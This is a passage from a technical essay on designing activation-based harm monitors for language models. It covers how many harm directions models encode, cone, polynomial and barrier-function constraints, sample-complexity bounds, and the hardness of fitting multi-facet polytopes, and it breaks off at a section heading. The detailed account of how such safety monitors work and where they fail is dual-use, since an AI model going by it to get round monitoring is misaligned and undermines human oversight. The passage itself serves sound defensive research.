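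These estimates may be misleading. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) traces them to activations moving apart in the early layers. All the distances grow by similar amounts, which pushes the ratios between them towards one and raises the estimated dimension. Intrinsic dimension also includes every kind of variation, such as topic, grammar and language, most of which has little to do with harm, so it can overestimate the number of constraints needed. It can also underestimate that number, because a one-dimensional curve can wind through many directions.

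Comparing the directions for different kinds of harm gives more direct evidence. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) fitted one linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hate. In every layer but the second-to-last, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the "energy" of the 55 probe directions, the sum of their squared lengths.

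This result is not conclusive. Each probe used only 10 harmful prompts, with 10 prompts from a general instruction dataset as the safe baseline, so part of the shared direction may reflect a difference in style between the two datasets. The 95% cutoff could also hide real differences between harms. If every probe direction had a shared part of length 1 and a separate part of length 0.22, the test would still find a single direction.

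Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and fitted new probes, which still had high accuracy. They take this as a sign that each kind of harm has a more complicated structure. The result shows that more than one direction carries information about harm, but a monitor may need only one, since the extra directions may all flag the same texts.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, used better-matched prompts, such as a request to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation paired with the same request about heirloom tomatoes. For each of 11 categories, they computed the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then subtracted the part that pointed in the general harm direction. To test whether the remainder still carried information about harm, they added it to the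 activations of harmless instructions and asked the model whether those instructions could cause harm.

The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the one for hate raised the rate of "harmful" answers by 60.6 percentage points. The remainders for other categories had little or no effect, which suggests that they mostly encode the topic. The ranking of categories by effect was similar across the models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. These models therefore seem to have several harm directions, though probably fewer than one per category.

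The number may also depend on the layer. Park and colleagues added each remainder at a layer where it was perpendicular to the general harm direction, but it usually moved activations in later layers towards that direction. If models merge specific harms into a common signal as they process a text, a monitor on a late layer could need fewer facets than one on an early layer. Uehara and colleagues' results for Qwen2-1.5B fit this idea. With K fixed at 2, average accuracy rose from 81.2% at layer 4 to 89.0% at layer 28. They found no such trend in the base version of a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B.

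The number of constraints also depends on how broadly the builder defines harm. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, found that one direction at a well-chosen layer separated safe from unsafe text across several domains and 16 languages other than English. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) compares the direction for harmful content with the direction for unsafe tool use by AI agents, and reports that the two were nearly perpendicular through most layers. Each direction was worse at ranking examples of the other risk. A monitor that has to cover both risks will probably need at least two directions.

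I think these results point to one dominant direction for harmful content and a handful of weaker ones, but it would be wrong to state this as a number.

If the true number of dimensions is around three, even a round boundary with a 10% gap needs only a few dozen facets. If it is ten, a round boundary needs at least 19,000, while a boundary with a few flat sides might need only eleven. These studies measured directions but did not determine how the boundary curves between them.

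### Curved constraints

If the boundary curves, the builder can replace many flat constraints with curved ones. The ball that needs 10³⁹ facets in 100 dimensions needs only one curved constraint, x₁² + … + x_d² ≤ 1.1, which flags everything more than about 1.05 units from the centre.

Uehara and colleagues tried cones. Each cone has an axis φ of length 1, a tip a = ξφ at a distance ξ along that axis, and an opening angle α. For a point z in the encoder's feature space, its score is

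s(z) = φ·(z − a) − ‖z − a‖ cos α

where ‖z − a‖ is the distance from the tip to z. The score is positive when the direction from the tip to z is within α of the axis, and the monitor flags z if any cone gives it a positive score. Take a cone with its tip at (2, 0), an axis along the first coordinate and α = 45°. It flags (4, 1), which is 27° off the axis, but not (4, 3), which is 56° off. The flat facet x₁ ≤ 2 would flag both. At α = 90° the cosine is zero and the cone becomes a flat facet.

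A cone narrower than 90° is a convex shape around harmful points, so the safe region outside it need not be convex. Cones can therefore separate some safe and harmful points that no safe polytope can. In the earlier example, a history of chemical warfare is at (4, 0), a bread recipe is at (0, 4) and a weapon request is at (2, 2). One cone that opens along the diagonal can flag the request without flagging the other two.

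With 36 constraints on all of BeaverTails, the cones reached an accuracy of 0.956, against 0.940 for flat facets, or about 470 fewer mistakes on a test set of 29,414 texts. The improvement came from fewer false alarms. Averaged over separate tests for the 14 categories, the false positive rate was 3.8% for the cones and 7.9% for the flat facets, while the false negative rate was 5.7% for the cones and 5.3% for the flat facets. Part of the drop in false alarms could be due to the cones having a stricter threshold for flagging, so a comparison at equal false positive rates would be more informative.

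Uehara and colleagues offer an explanation unrelated to curvature. Their code rescaled every cone axis to length 1 but left the flat facets' directions unscaled, with lengths from 4.9 to 17.3. Multiplying a facet's direction and threshold by the same positive number doesn't change which points it flags, so unscaled flat facets can still represent the same regions, but the scaling does affect training. Training pushes scores to clear the threshold by a fixed amount, and a point must be about 3.5 times as far from the boundary to reach that amount for the facet with the shortest direction as for the one with the longest.

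Two of their other results support this explanation. One comes from a cylinder constraint, another curved shape they tested. It treats a point as safe only if it is at least r from the cylinder's axis and its position along that axis is between 0 and ξ. In training, 27 of the 36 radii shrank to exactly zero, which left two parallel flat boundaries per constraint. This mostly flat monitor, with directions rescaled to length 1, still had an accuracy of 0.950, closing well over half of the gap to the cones. It isn't a perfect substitute for a rescaled polytope, because each constraint has two flat sides. The cylinder failed as a curved shape, since on Qwen2-1.5B it didn't beat the best flat facets in any category and scored 0.606 for violence, compared with 0.884 for flat facets.

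The other result comes from monitors fitted to one category at a time, where two facets were usually enough. With the same encoder-based starting directions, cones beat flat facets in five categories, lost in five and tied in two, with average accuracies of 97.0% for cones and 96.9% for flat facets. With starting directions from plain clustering, flat facets won in 10 of 13 categories. Curvature may still help where harmful texts point in very similar directions. The cones for child abuse and self-harm narrowed to about 50°, and accuracy for child abuse rose from 95.7% to 97.4%. But the comparison of 0.956 with 0.940 is weak evidence for curved boundaries until someone repeats it with rescaled flat facets.

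Polynomials are a more general way to curve a boundary. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add higher powers to a linear probe's score:

w·x − b + Σ λᵣ (uᵣ·x)² + Σ λ′ᵣ (u′ᵣ·x)³ + …

Each u is a learned direction and each λ is a learned weight. The paper used 64 directions for each power, up to the fifth. The squared terms alone can describe a round boundary in k directions with k terms, so a ball in 10 directions would take 10 terms instead of at least 19,000 facets.

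They tested the probes on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed harm and false alarms into one percentage:

| Model | Linear probe | Fifth-order polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The polynomials scored higher every time, but only slightly. With only about 1,700 test prompts, a difference of one point is close to what chance could produce. However, Oldfield and colleagues report larger gains, up to 10% in accuracy, for particular kinds of harm on some models. The linear probe on Gemma scored 97.83 on held-out training data and 88.03 on the test set, a drop more than ten times the polynomial's gain. For these prompts, the shape of the boundary seems to matter much less than how well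 the training data match the test set.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, go further and make each constraint a small neural network. A barrier function b_k gives an activation a score that should be at least zero if it is safe. The K constraints combine as in the Safety Polytope, and the researchers merge them into a single smooth function,

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(h)) + … + e^(−κb_K(h)))

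which is never higher than the lowest of the K scores and at most (ln K)/κ below it. With K = 14 and κ = 100, that is a difference of at most 0.026. If B(h) is at least zero, the activation h satisfies every constraint. BarrierSteer uses B to push activations back towards the safe region while the model writes, so its results measure how often the model produces harmful text, which is not the same as how well a monitor detects it.

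Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm on Qwen2-1.5B. Without any barrier, 22.77% of the model's answers were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.74% on average across all 14 kinds, which is further evidence that different harms share a direction. All 14 together reduced it to 0.86%. When the researchers replaced the neural networks with linear probes and changed nothing else, the rate was 2.89%. These flat constraints achieved about nine-tenths of the neural networks' reduction, but left more than three times as many harmful answers. This is the best evidence here that curvature helps, but it comes from one small model.

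## How many labelled examples the constraints require

Each extra facet gives a monitor more freedom to fit its training labels, so it takes more labelled examples to show that a good fit reflects a real pattern. The usual estimate from learning theory is proportional to K log K, where K is the number of facets, which makes it about 43 times larger for 20 facets than for 2. These estimates are much less useful for predicting the total number of examples needed than for comparing different numbers of facets. Depending on the theorem, the estimate for 20 facets on 4,096-dimensional activations ranges from about a billion to trillions of examples, while single-facet probes in 2026 came close to their best performance with fewer than 100.

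### How many points K facets can label freely

The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For a single facet, it is d + 1. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in 1989 that it is exactly 2K + 1 for K facets in the plane, so two facets have a VC dimension of 5.

In the plane, two facets can produce all 32 safe/harmful labellings of five points on a circle. Going round the circle, the harmful points form at most two unbroken runs, because a safe point must separate one run from the next, and a single line can cut off each run. For any six points, some labelling is impossible with two facets. If all six are corners of their convex hull, alternating labels give three harmful points, and no line can cut off two of them without also cutting off a safe one, so two lines are not enough. If one of the six lies in the convex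 hull of the others, no polytope can contain the other five and exclude it.

In higher dimensions, the upper bound comes from counting labellings. One facet can label m points in at most (em/(d+1))^(d+1) ways, where e ≈ 2.718 and m is at least d + 1. The verdict of K facets depends only on their K separate labellings, so together they can produce at most this number to the power K. Labelling m points in every way takes 2^m labellings, which requires

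m ≤ K(d+1) log₂(em/(d+1))

The logarithm of K appears because m is also on the right-hand side. Setting m = cK(d+1) gives c ≤ log₂(ecK), so c, the number of points per adjustable parameter, can grow roughly as log K. Blumer and colleagues' bound on the VC dimension, with the constant that *VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* (2026) quotes, is

2(d+1) K log₂(3K)

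This could be an overestimate, because many combinations of facets produce the same labelling. Several papers in learning theory assumed that the true value was proportional to dK. Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa (2018), in *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension*, showed that this is wrong when d is 4 or more. They constructed sets of about dK log K points, up to a constant factor, that K facets can label in every way. They start with a family of boxes in d/2 dimensions. For any selection of these boxes, K points can be placed so that every selected box contains at least one of them and the other boxes contain none. They then turn each box into a point and each of the K points into a halfspace.

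The logarithm in this construction matters only once K reaches the dozens. For smaller K, a simpler argument gives an equally good lower bound. If K small clusters of d points each are placed far apart on a sphere, each cluster can have its own facet passing through all its points. Tilting a facet slightly puts any chosen points of its cluster on the harmful side, so K facets can label dK points in every possible way. For K = 20 and d = 4,096, the VC dimension is therefore between 81,920 and about 968,000.

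Blumer and colleagues also showed how many examples are enough for a given VC dimension V. If some polytope with K facets fits the true labels, a learner that fits its whole sample needs about (8V/ε) log₂(13/ε) examples to reach error ε with high probability. At ε = 0.05, this is about 1,280 examples per unit of V, or 54 million for 2 facets and 1.2 billion for 20. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that the least favourable distribution of texts requires at least (V − 1)/(32ε) examples. For 20 facets, that is about 51,000, so theory alone leaves a range of more than four orders of magnitude.

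The factor of 43 is also less reliable than it seems, because it compares 20 log 20 with 2 log 2, and log 2 is small. The bound itself contains log(3K), which gives a factor of 23, while the simple lower bound dK grows by a factor of 10. A builder who goes from 2 facets to 20 should probably plan for 10 to 25 times as many examples if the monitor was already short of data.

### Replacing the dimension with the margin

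A wide margin limits how many points a facet can label freely, regardless of the number of dimensions. Suppose a facet whose boundary passes through the origin can label n points in the unit ball in every possible way, with a margin of at least γ. Write the labels as yᵢ = ±1. For each labelling, some direction w of length 1 gives yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ for every point. Adding these inequalities shows that the vector y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ has length at least nγ, whatever the labels. But averaged over all labellings, its squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of the xᵢ, which is at most n. So n²γ² ≤ n, and n is at most 1/γ². With a margin of 0.1, a facet can label at most 100 points freely, even in a million dimensions.

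Gottlieb and colleagues extend this to K facets with thresholds. Their bound on the VC dimension has the same form as before, except that (2/γ + 1)² replaces d + 1 whenever it is smaller. The table gives both bounds for d = 4,096.

| Margin γ | Value that replaces d + 1 | Bound for K = 2 | Bound for K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 59 | 608 | 13,900 |
| 0.1 | 441 | 4,560 | 104,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,681 | 17,400 | 397,000 |
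| 0.03 | 4,579 | 47,300 | 1,080,000 |
| 0.01 | 40,401 | 418,000 | 9,550,000 |
| margin not used | 4,097 | 42,400 | 968,000 |

The margin helps only if γ is above about 0.032. At 0.1, it reduces the bound by a factor of nine. The bound depends on K in the same way with or without the margin, so a wide margin reduces the total, but an extra facet still increases it by the same proportion.

Builders can't get γ directly from their training settings. Chen and colleagues set a "margin" between 0.5 and 20 for their BeaverTails runs, but this is a target for the raw score. Converting it to γ requires dividing by the length of the facet's direction and by the length of the longest feature vector, and the result is still only a target.

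The fat-shattering dimension is a version of the VC dimension that requires a margin. A monitor with K facets scores a point x by the largest value of w·x − b over its facets, and flags the point if the score is above zero. A set of points is shattered at scale γ if, for every labelling, some choice of facets puts the score at least γ above a reference level at the points labelled harmful and at least γ below it at those labelled safe. The reference level can differ between points but must stay the same across labellings. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set that can be shattered at that scale. It rises as γ shrinks, because a smaller gap is easier to achieve.

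Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations*, proved that this dimension is at most of order K log K / γ² for points in the unit ball if no direction w or threshold b is larger than 1. The bound needs this size limit because multiplying w and b by 1,000 makes every gap in the scores 1,000 times larger without changing which points the monitor flags. Without the limit, the dimension is of order dK log K at every scale when d is at least 4. They also found a mistake in an earlier proof of a more general bound.

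### The sample bound in the Safety Polytope paper

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues use these results to estimate how many examples the Safety Polytope needs. Their bound is of order

(1/ε²) × [(K log K / γ²) log²(1/ε) + log(1/δ)]

where δ is the allowed probability of an unrepresentative sample. They list three assumptions: the encoder is restricted in some way, a polytope separates the data perfectly, and training can find a solution. None of the three is safe here. The encoder in their experiments has 67 million trainable weights. Perfect separation is impossible on the raw BeaverTails labels, because annotators gave some texts both labels. And finding a separating polytope with the smallest K is computationally hard even when one exists.

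The derivation also has a gap. It relies on a theorem from Anthony and Bartlett's 1999 textbook, in which the number of examples is at most

(256/ε²) × [18 F ln²(128/ε) + ln(16/δ)]

Here F is the fat-shattering dimension at scale ε/256, but Chen and colleagues use the dimension at scale γ. This is valid only if γ is no larger than ε/256, which is about 0.0002 when ε is 0.05. A margin of γ = 0.1 is 512 times that limit. Because the dimension grows with the inverse square of the scale, the substitution can make the bound about 262,000 times too small.

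At the correct scale of 0.0002, the margin no longer gives an advantage. The expression (2/γ + 1)² is about 105 million, far above the 4,097 it is supposed to replace. The bound of order dK log K is then the smaller of the two, so the number of examples still depends on d.

The bound would be unusable even without this problem. At ε = 0.05, the factor 256/ε² is 102,400 and 18 ln²(128/ε) is about 1,109, so the theorem requires about 114 million examples per unit of dimension. With K = 20 and γ = 0.1, the table's bound of 104,000 on the dimension would raise the requirement to about 12 trillion examples. BeaverTails has 99,734 distinct pairs, too few for the theorem to guarantee any error below 100%, even for a class of dimension 1.

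Much of this excess comes from using a very general theorem. Gottlieb and colleagues prove a bound that grows roughly as 1/ε instead of 1/ε² when a polytope separates the data perfectly, as Chen and colleagues assume, though the algorithm behind it is far too slow to run. At ε = 0.05, that change alone reduces the bound by a factor of 20. The bound in the appendix still correctly shows that more facets and a narrower margin both require more data, but it can't be used to determine whether 10,000 examples are enough for 20 facets.

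### Tokens, encoders and rare harms

All these bounds assume that examples are independent, but the examples in token-level training data are not. When training against attacks, Chen and colleagues counted every token as a separate example. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, an author and a label, so the 200th token of a text adds much less information than a new text would.

*Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) includes a result by Janson that shows how much dependence between examples can weaken a guarantee. His bound relies on sorting the examples into groups so that no two dependent examples share a group, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of groups needed. If all 200 tokens of a text depend on one another, they need 200 groups, so 1,000 such texts give the same guarantee as 1,000 independent examples. For a fixed monitor,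 the chance that the error rate in this sample is too low by five percentage points or more is then at most 0.7%. Treating the 200,000 tokens as independent would reduce that bound to e^(−1000).

Counting each text as one example is the most pessimistic case. If the monitor's errors on any two tokens of the same text have a correlation of 0.1, 200 tokens from that text carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. *EpiKV* (2026), a study of memory use in language models, cautiously counts whole reasoning traces instead of tokens, which leaves 72 independent samples on one mathematics benchmark and 11 or fewer on another.

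Whole texts can depend on each other too. BeaverTails has about 20 times as many labelled pairs as distinct questions, so the effective N depends heavily on what counts as independent. This dependence also affects how test data should be set aside. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) keeps all answers to a question on the same side of the split, after related rows in both training and test data had inflated earlier results. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe's accuracy was 0.244 when paired examples were split at random and 0.56 when pairs stayed together. The random split pushed accuracy below chance because each test example had a near-copy in the training data with the opposite label. Repeated BeaverTails pairs usually have the same label, so splitting them between training and test data would overstate a monitor's performance.

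If the encoder is trained, the calculation must also include its weights. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers is roughly of order WL log W. With 67 million weights, two layers and all constants set to 1, this comes to a few billion. Going from 2 facets to 20 adds only 0.4% more weights, so K barely affects the bound. Extra facets can still require more labelled examples, but a worst-case bound for the whole monitor is too coarse to show the increase.

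A low overall error rate can hide failures on rare harms. Suppose one kind of harm makes up 0.5% of 100,000 training texts. All the safe texts help rule out positions for that harm's facet, but only 500 texts show what it should catch. A monitor could miss every text of this kind and still have an overall error well below 5%. To guarantee that it misses at most a tenth of them, ε would have to be 0.0005, which is 100 times stricter than 5% and requires at least 100 times as many examples under any of the bounds above.

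Adding facets spreads the harmful examples more thinly. If 55,000 harmful texts were divided evenly among 20 facets, each facet would have 2,750, fewer than its 4,097 parameters. An uneven division would leave some facets with far fewer. Randomly sampling more texts from the same source helps slowly, because only one new text in 200 is of the rare kind. Deliberately collecting or writing examples of that kind is much more efficient.

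### How few examples a single probe needs

Measured results are far more encouraging than the bounds. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained linear probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations and tested them on conversations from other sources. One set of probes was trained to detect replies that could lead to injury if someone followed them. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

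On Gemma-3-27B, these harm probes scored 0.80 to 0.89 with 80 training examples, depending on which model wrote the examples, and 0.86 to 0.91 with 590. Some models need more, since harm probes on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B were still improving at 590 examples. Probes that checked whether a reply followed the user's instruction typically needed several hundred. For the harm probes, how well the training data matched the test data mattered more than the number of examples. The same type of probe scored at least 0.98 when its training data came from the test sources, so a few hundred well-matched examples would probably help more than many thousands of poorly matched ones.

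Checkervarty attributed the difference between concepts to how well one kind of example substitutes for another. For any single kind of conversation, a probe made half of its total improvement within about 7 to 17 examples. A harm probe trained on one kind also did fairly well on the others, with an AUROC of 0.86 on synthetic examples and 0.75 on real ones. This is consistent with the evidence that different harms share a dominant direction.

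The paper estimates that a concept with n kinds needs about 1 + 2(n − 1)(1 − T) times as many examples as a single kind, where T is the average transfer score between kinds. For the 14 BeaverTails categories, the two transfer scores would give multipliers of 4.6 and 7.5, so a single probe might make half of its improvement within roughly 30 to 90 examples. This extrapolation is loose because the rule was within a factor of two on 20 of 27 tests, and nobody has measured transfer between these 14 categories in the same way.

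Results for other concepts are similar. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes trained on 90 examples had an AUROC above 0.81 on all six models. Using 900 examples raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.11.

For rare harms, the most relevant evidence comes from Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty with very few positive examples. With 1 to 10 positives, a large set of negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) worked better than using only as many negatives as positives. The table shows the average gains for the five best types of probe. Recall is the share of positives caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

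| Task | Positives | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

Safety datasets usually have plenty of harmless text, so adding negatives is an easy way to improve a facet with few examples, but the gain may not hold on different data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. They also had a language model write extra positives. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling it with real examples, but 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the model's style. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so a subtle kind of harm could well need more examples.

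These numbers are consistent with the theory, because its bound is for the least favourable distribution and real activations are not distributed that way. Under that distribution, one facet in 4,096 dimensions would require at least 2,560 examples to reach 5% error. A facet with thousands of weights can fit any labels on only 80 examples, so its success on new texts must come from the structure of the activations and from limits on the weights during training. A strong shared harm direction is easy to find with so few examples, but the weaker directions that would justify extra facets may take more.

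These studies also tested one probe at a time. If each facet needed 80 examples, 20 facets would need only 1,600, but this assumes that the builder knows which harmful examples belong to which facet. The labels "safe" and "harmful" don't include that information, so the builder has to learn both the grouping and the facets' positions from the same examples.

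## Fitting the constraints

A computer can quickly find one facet that separates a dataset, but no known method quickly finds two for every dataset. For K = 20 facets on 4,096-dimensional activations with a margin of 0.01, methods with guarantees could take more than 10⁷⁰ steps. Builders therefore use gradient descent, with a rule of thumb for dividing the harmful examples among the facets. This is fast but has no guarantee, and in the Safety Polytope it left many facets unused.

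### Why two facets are harder than one

Each example gives one linear condition on a single facet. A safe example x requires w·x ≤ b and a harmful one requires w·x > b, where the unknowns are the d numbers in w and the threshold b. Linear programming, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, finds a solution in polynomial time if one exists. The perceptron, a simpler method from the 1950s, goes through the examples and adjusts w whenever it gets one wrong. *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the perceptron's running time as about d/(γ²ε), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 4,096, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is about 8 million steps.

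With two facets, a safe example must satisfy both constraints, but a harmful example only has to violate at least one, and its label doesn't show which. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) calls this the credit assignment problem and traces it to work by Baum in 1990. If the builder knew which facet should reject each harmful example, linear programming could fit each facet separately. But there are about 10³⁰ ways to divide just 100 harmful examples between two facets.

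Linear programming also relies on a property that the "or" removes: if two choices of w and b both satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does their average. With two facets, the average of two solutions can fail. In the earlier table, the facets x₁ ≤ 1.5 and x₂ ≤ 1.5 classify all six texts correctly, and so do the same facets in the opposite order. The average of these two solutions is two copies of the facet x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3, which flags F but misses D and E.

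### What improper learning allows

Proper learning requires the output to have the same form as the target, here an intersection of K halfspaces. As with Megiddo's problem of deciding whether two facets are enough, no polynomial-time method can always do this for K = 2 unless P = NP. Patel and Vempala cite a proof that, when K can vary, it is hard even to find a polytope with almost d times as many facets as the true one. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, even with a margin it is hard to find any polytope with a fixed number of facets that does better than random guessing.

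Improper learning lets the output take any form, which is acceptable for a monitor because only the texts it flags matter. In theoretical work the output is often a polynomial, and the monitor flags a text if the polynomial's value is on the wrong side of zero. For two facets with a margin, the fastest general method that Diakonikolas and colleagues know of takes time d^O(log(1/γ)) and outputs a polynomial of degree O(log(1/γ)). If the degree were 7, which is about right for γ = 0.01 with the hidden constant set to 1, a polynomial in 4,096 coordinates would have about 4 × 10²¹ coefficients, too many to score even one token in practice.

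Sherstov proved that, without a margin, an intersection of two halfspaces can require a polynomial whose degree is proportional to d, so fitting a polynomial can take exponential time.

### Two algorithms from 2026

Alman and colleagues found the first method that takes less than exponential time for two facets on arbitrary data. Its running time for K facets is 2^(√d·(log d)^O(K)), up to polynomial factors. It needs no margin and works for any rule that depends only on which side of each of K boundaries a point lies on. Such rules include safe polytopes, harm polytopes and the exclusive-or rule.

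For two facets, the algorithm looks for a part of the space where credit assignment is unnecessary. It picks a random direction and keeps only the points that lie far enough along it. If this direction is close enough to facet 1's, nearly all the remaining points lie on the same side of facet 1. When that is the safe side, the labels depend only on facet 2, and linear programming can find it. When it is the harmful side, nearly all the points are harmful, which is also useful. There is no way to know in advance which directions are good, so the algorithm has to try about 2^√d of them, with logarithmic factors in the exponent.

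The method's running time grows very quickly with K. At d = 4,096 and K = 20, with the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent in the running time is about 10²⁰, compared with 4,096 for a running time of 2^d.

Patel and Vempala assume a margin, which makes the dependence on K much milder. Their running time is

2^O(√(d log(1/γ) log K))

multiplied by a polynomial in K, 1/ε and 1/γ. At d = 4,096, K = 20 and γ = 0.01, the exponent is about 238 with natural logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1. For K = 2 it would be about 114.

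Their method looks for one useful facet at a time, meaning a facet that flags some harmful text and very little safe text. With the values above, the steps are as follows:

1. Draw a very large number of safe examples and consider every facet that flags none of them. Any such facet will flag very few new safe texts, because such a large sample would almost certainly have exposed it otherwise.
2. Draw about 85 harmful examples and keep only the facets that flag all of them.
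3. Pick one of the remaining facets at random. Each example has added one linear condition, so these facets form a convex set, and known methods can sample from such a set in polynomial time.
4. Test the facet on new examples. If it isn't useful, start again with a new sample.
5. Combine many useful facets into one accurate rule, a process called boosting.

Step 2 leaves credit assignment to chance, relying on a single facet to flag all 85 harmful examples. At least one of the 20 true facets must flag a twentieth or more of the harmful texts. The chance that this facet flags all 85 examples is at least 1 in 20⁸⁵, or about 1 in 10¹¹¹, so the method may need about 10¹¹¹ attempts. Step 1 also uses on the order of 10¹¹¹ safe examples. These explicit settings give larger numbers than the general formula, which gives 2^238 ≈ 4 × 10⁷¹ with its constant set to 1.

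When the lucky draw happens, the true facet survives step 2, along with every facet very close to it. Together these make up only about γ^d of all possible facets, or 1 in 10^8,192. The useless facets that survive make up an even smaller share, because a facet that flags hardly any harmful text is very unlikely to flag all 85 examples. A random pick from the surviving facets is therefore probably useful. Each additional harmful example would eliminate more useless facets, but it would also make the lucky draw up to 20 times rarer.

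Ordinary boosting trains each new rule with more weight on earlier mistakes, then combines all the rules by majority vote. Patel and Vempala also give a version for data with a soft margin. It finds a useful facet, sets aside every text that facet flags, and uses the remaining texts to find another. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the texts each facet flags are harmful, so false alarms make up at most ε of all texts. The result is again a safe polytope, but it can have an enormous number of facets, because each may flag only a tiny fraction of the texts.

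Whether this method is the fastest depends on the margin. The table compares its bound with two older ones that Patel and Vempala cite, for K = 20 and d = 4,096. The calculations use natural logarithms, set hidden constants to 1 and leave out polynomial factors.

| Method | Bound | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and Servedio | (log K / γ)^(√(1/γ) log K) | 10¹⁴ | 10⁷⁴ | 10³²⁹ |
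| Goel and Klivans | K^(1/γ) | 10¹³ | 10¹³⁰ | 10^1,301 |
| Patel and Vempala | 2^√(d log(1/γ) log K) | 10⁵¹ | 10⁷² | 10⁸⁸ |

The hidden constants are in the exponents, so the true values could differ by many orders of magnitude. Klivans and Servedio also define the margin slightly differently. The general pattern is still that the new method is much better for narrow margins, while the older ones are better for wide margins because d doesn't appear in their exponents.

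### Lower bounds, and what changed in late 2026

Patel and Vempala's method is close to the best possible among statistical-query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data, such as the share of harmful texts that score above 2 in some direction. The best-known methods for many learning problems can work this way. Klivans and Sherstov proved in 2007 that any statistical-query algorithm takes about 2^√d time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, to learn √d facets (64 at d = 4,096) with a margin that shrinks polynomially in d. Patel and Vempala's exponent also grows as √d, so it differs from this lower bound only by logarithmic factors.

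Other lower bounds apply to every kind of algorithm but rest on unproven assumptions. In *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, Tiegel (2024) assumed that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve even approximately, such as finding the shortest step between two grid points. Under this assumption, even improper learning takes more than polynomial time once K grows faster than log log d. Patel and Vempala give the bound as d^Ω(K/log K) for K up to √d. Tiegel's proof uses "parallel pancakes", data that lie in thin parallel layers along one hidden direction and follow a bell curve in every other direction.

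No comparable lower bound exists for a fixed K such as 2. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (October 2026) still lists efficient learning of intersections on arbitrary data as a major open question.

Gottlieb and colleagues used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that proper learning with a margin takes time nearly exponential in K/(16γ²). *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that solving logical formulas takes exponential time in the worst case. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026, so the proof by Gottlieb and colleagues no longer supports this lower bound. The hardness result for proper learning with K = 2 assumes only P ≠ NP, so it isn't affected.

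The refutation won't speed up any real training run. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

Anthropic announced the second discovery, a new way to solve a lattice problem related to two forms of encryption designed to resist quantum computers, according to Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI*. This is a reason to be less confident in Tiegel's assumption, but it would overturn his lattice-based bound only if the method, or an extension of it, also efficiently approximates the general lattice problems he used. An exponential-time algorithm, such as the one in *Finding a Shortest Vector and More in 2^(n/2+o(n)) Time* (2026), is compatible with the assumption. Tiegel's statistical-query bounds and those of Klivans and Sherstov don't depend on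 lattices.

*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026), which appeared in November, considers facets that each use fewer than log d coordinates. Under another lattice-based assumption, polynomial-time learning is still impossible when the number of such facets grows with d. So limiting each facet to a few features wouldn't make fitting easy in the worst case.

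### The Convex Polytope Machine

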